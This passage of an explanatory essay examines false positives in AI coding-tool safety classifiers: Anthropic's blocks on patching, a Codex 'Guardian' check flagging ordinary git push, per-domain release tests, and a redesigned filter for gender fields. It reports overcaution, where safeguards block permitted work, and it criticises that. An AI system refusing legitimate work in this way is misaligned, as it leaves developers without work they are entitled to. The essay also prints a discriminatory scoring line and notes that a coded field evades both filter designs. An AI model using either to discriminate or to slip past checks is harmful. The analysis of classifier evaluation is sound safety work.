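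This block looks like a mistake under Anthropic's own rules. The company says anyone can use its generally available models to find vulnerabilities in their own source code and patch known issues. The right remedy is a more accurate classifier, since developers shouldn't have to verify their identity to fix one line. The developer also wanted to check whether published exploits could be adapted to attack their services. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt exploit validation, so identity verification makes more sense for that work.

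The privacy burden is real but somewhat lighter than the post suggests. Organizations that already have a data-retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models can keep it in the program. An outside company, Persona, holds the identity documents and selfies. Anthropic can view the records, for example to review an appeal, but says it doesn't copy or store the images.

The post leaves out other burdens. Approval covers work on an organization's own systems, so a consultant needs separate approval to use the model on a client's code. Organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers face a more cautious review. By December 15, 2026, members with Defense Access must adopt a phishing-resistant login method and stop using API keys. These rules are useful because a stolen account would give a criminal the less restricted model.

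The developer's strongest argument is that criminals don't apply for permission and can use models without safeguards. If those models can do the same work, blocking a request prevents little harm and mostly delays defenders. The argument is weaker for attacks that only the most capable models can carry out.

### A test before each release

A small change can make a good filter much worse. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), a blog post about OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes a July 9, 2026 change to the prompting of Guardian, a safety check in the agent. The change caused Guardian to wrongly flag ordinary `git push` commands to private repositories as data theft. Programmers use `git push` constantly to upload their changes, so even a short test on everyday work should have caught the fault.

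A release test needs a fixed set of legitimate work and a set of real abuse. The legitimate set includes complete prompts, with open files and tool descriptions, and commands that an agent might run. The builder sets a limit on wrongful blocks for each domain before testing the new version.

In this invented test, every legitimate item comes from a different repository:

| Domain | Legitimate items | Old filter blocks | New filter blocks | Limit | Upper end of interval, new filter | Result |
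|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Web development | 3,000 | 6 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.29% | Pass |
| Health records | 1,000 | 90 | 3 | 1% | 0.88% | Pass |
| System tools | 1,000 | 12 | 25 | 1% | 3.7% | Fail |

The new filter would cut wrongful blocks from 2.2% to 0.6% overall but double them for people who write system tools. A test with only an overall limit of 1% would have approved the update. The test used here also limits each domain, and it compares each limit with the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, so a domain can't pass just because its sample is small.

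The builder then runs the same abusive items through both filters. Suppose the old filter catches 460 of 500 and the new one 455. That difference of five could come from 12 items that only the old filter caught and seven that only the new one caught. Reading the 12 shows which exemption let them through. The builder may accept missing some rude names, but should delay the update if any of the 12 is working malware.

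Some test items should come in pairs that share a word, such as a comment filter that lists "moron" and an error message that calls the user a moron. A filter that treats both items the same way doesn't distinguish between the two uses. For `git push`, one item could upload code to the team's own repository and the other could upload the team's passwords to a stranger's repository.

Cunningham and colleagues used a similar method for weapons classifiers. They set several classifiers to the same 0.1% flag rate on WildChat and compared how many of about 7,000 recorded attacks each one stopped. The attacks came from people whose work was not in the training data. A vendor of coding tools should likewise keep part of its test set away from the people who tune the filter. The vendor should also test on coding requests, because a filter can do well on general conversation and still wrongly flag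 `os.kill`.

A release test can also use the three groups of subjects from the exam-question test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. For code, a calendar could represent plainly harmless work, a patient database harmless work close to a sensitive field, and a security-testing tool work that the builder expects the filter to block. Blocks on the calendar would point to a general fault, while blocks on the database alone would suggest that the filter's boundary is in the wrong place.

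Builders should repeat the test whenever the filter, the model or the system prompt changes. Once a new version passes, it can run on live traffic for a while, with the old filter still deciding what to block. This would reveal problems that no fixed test set includes.

### A gender column under two designs

The complaint *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects* came from developers who needed a gender field for ordinary work. A naive filter checks every prompt and suggestion against a word list that includes "gender" and blocks matches without telling the user.

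In the hypothetical clinic application, this filter would block most prompts and stall suggestions that need the word. Renaming the column would barely help.

The simplest revision is to take "gender" off the list. The vendor may have put it there for a reason, though. A model could write code that marks down job applicants for being women:

`if applicant.gender == "female": score -= 10`

Every name in that line is legitimate, so an exemption for standard fields would let it through. The revised design therefore uses the word as a reason for a closer look in certain places:

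```
run the misuse classifier on the whole exchange, with no exemptions
for each suggestion:
    parse it as far as possible
    show it at once unless
        it contains a slur or insult, or
        it makes a decision based on gender, race or a similar field, or
        a quick check flags a comment or string
    otherwise, score it together with the surrounding code
        low score    -> show it
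        middle score -> show it with a warning and a reason
        high score   -> try another suggestion, then explain the block
```

| Task | Naive design | Revised design |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the calendar with `models.py` open | Prompt blocked | Works normally |
| Add the column to `models.py` | Suggestion stalls | Suggestion appears |
| Write FHIR's `"gender"` field in `fhir_export.py` | Suggestion stalls | Suggestion appears |
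| Check for valid codes in `validators.py` | Suggestion stalls | Closer look, then suggestion appears |
| Mark down women who apply for a job | Suggestion stalls | Closer look, then probably a warning |
| Mark down applicants by `PID-8`, a coded gender field | Suggestion appears | Suggestion appears |

A false alarm in the first check matters little, as the `validators.py` case shows. The first check flags the code for closer review because it makes a decision based on gender, but the developer notices only a slight delay.

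The revised design still makes mistakes. The second classifier may flag a medical rule as discrimination, such as a different normal range for women's blood tests. The developer would see a warning and could carry on. Someone determined to write the discriminatory line could also ignore the warning, or type it without the assistant. Neither design catches the last case, because `PID-8` looks like any other code until someone checks what it means.
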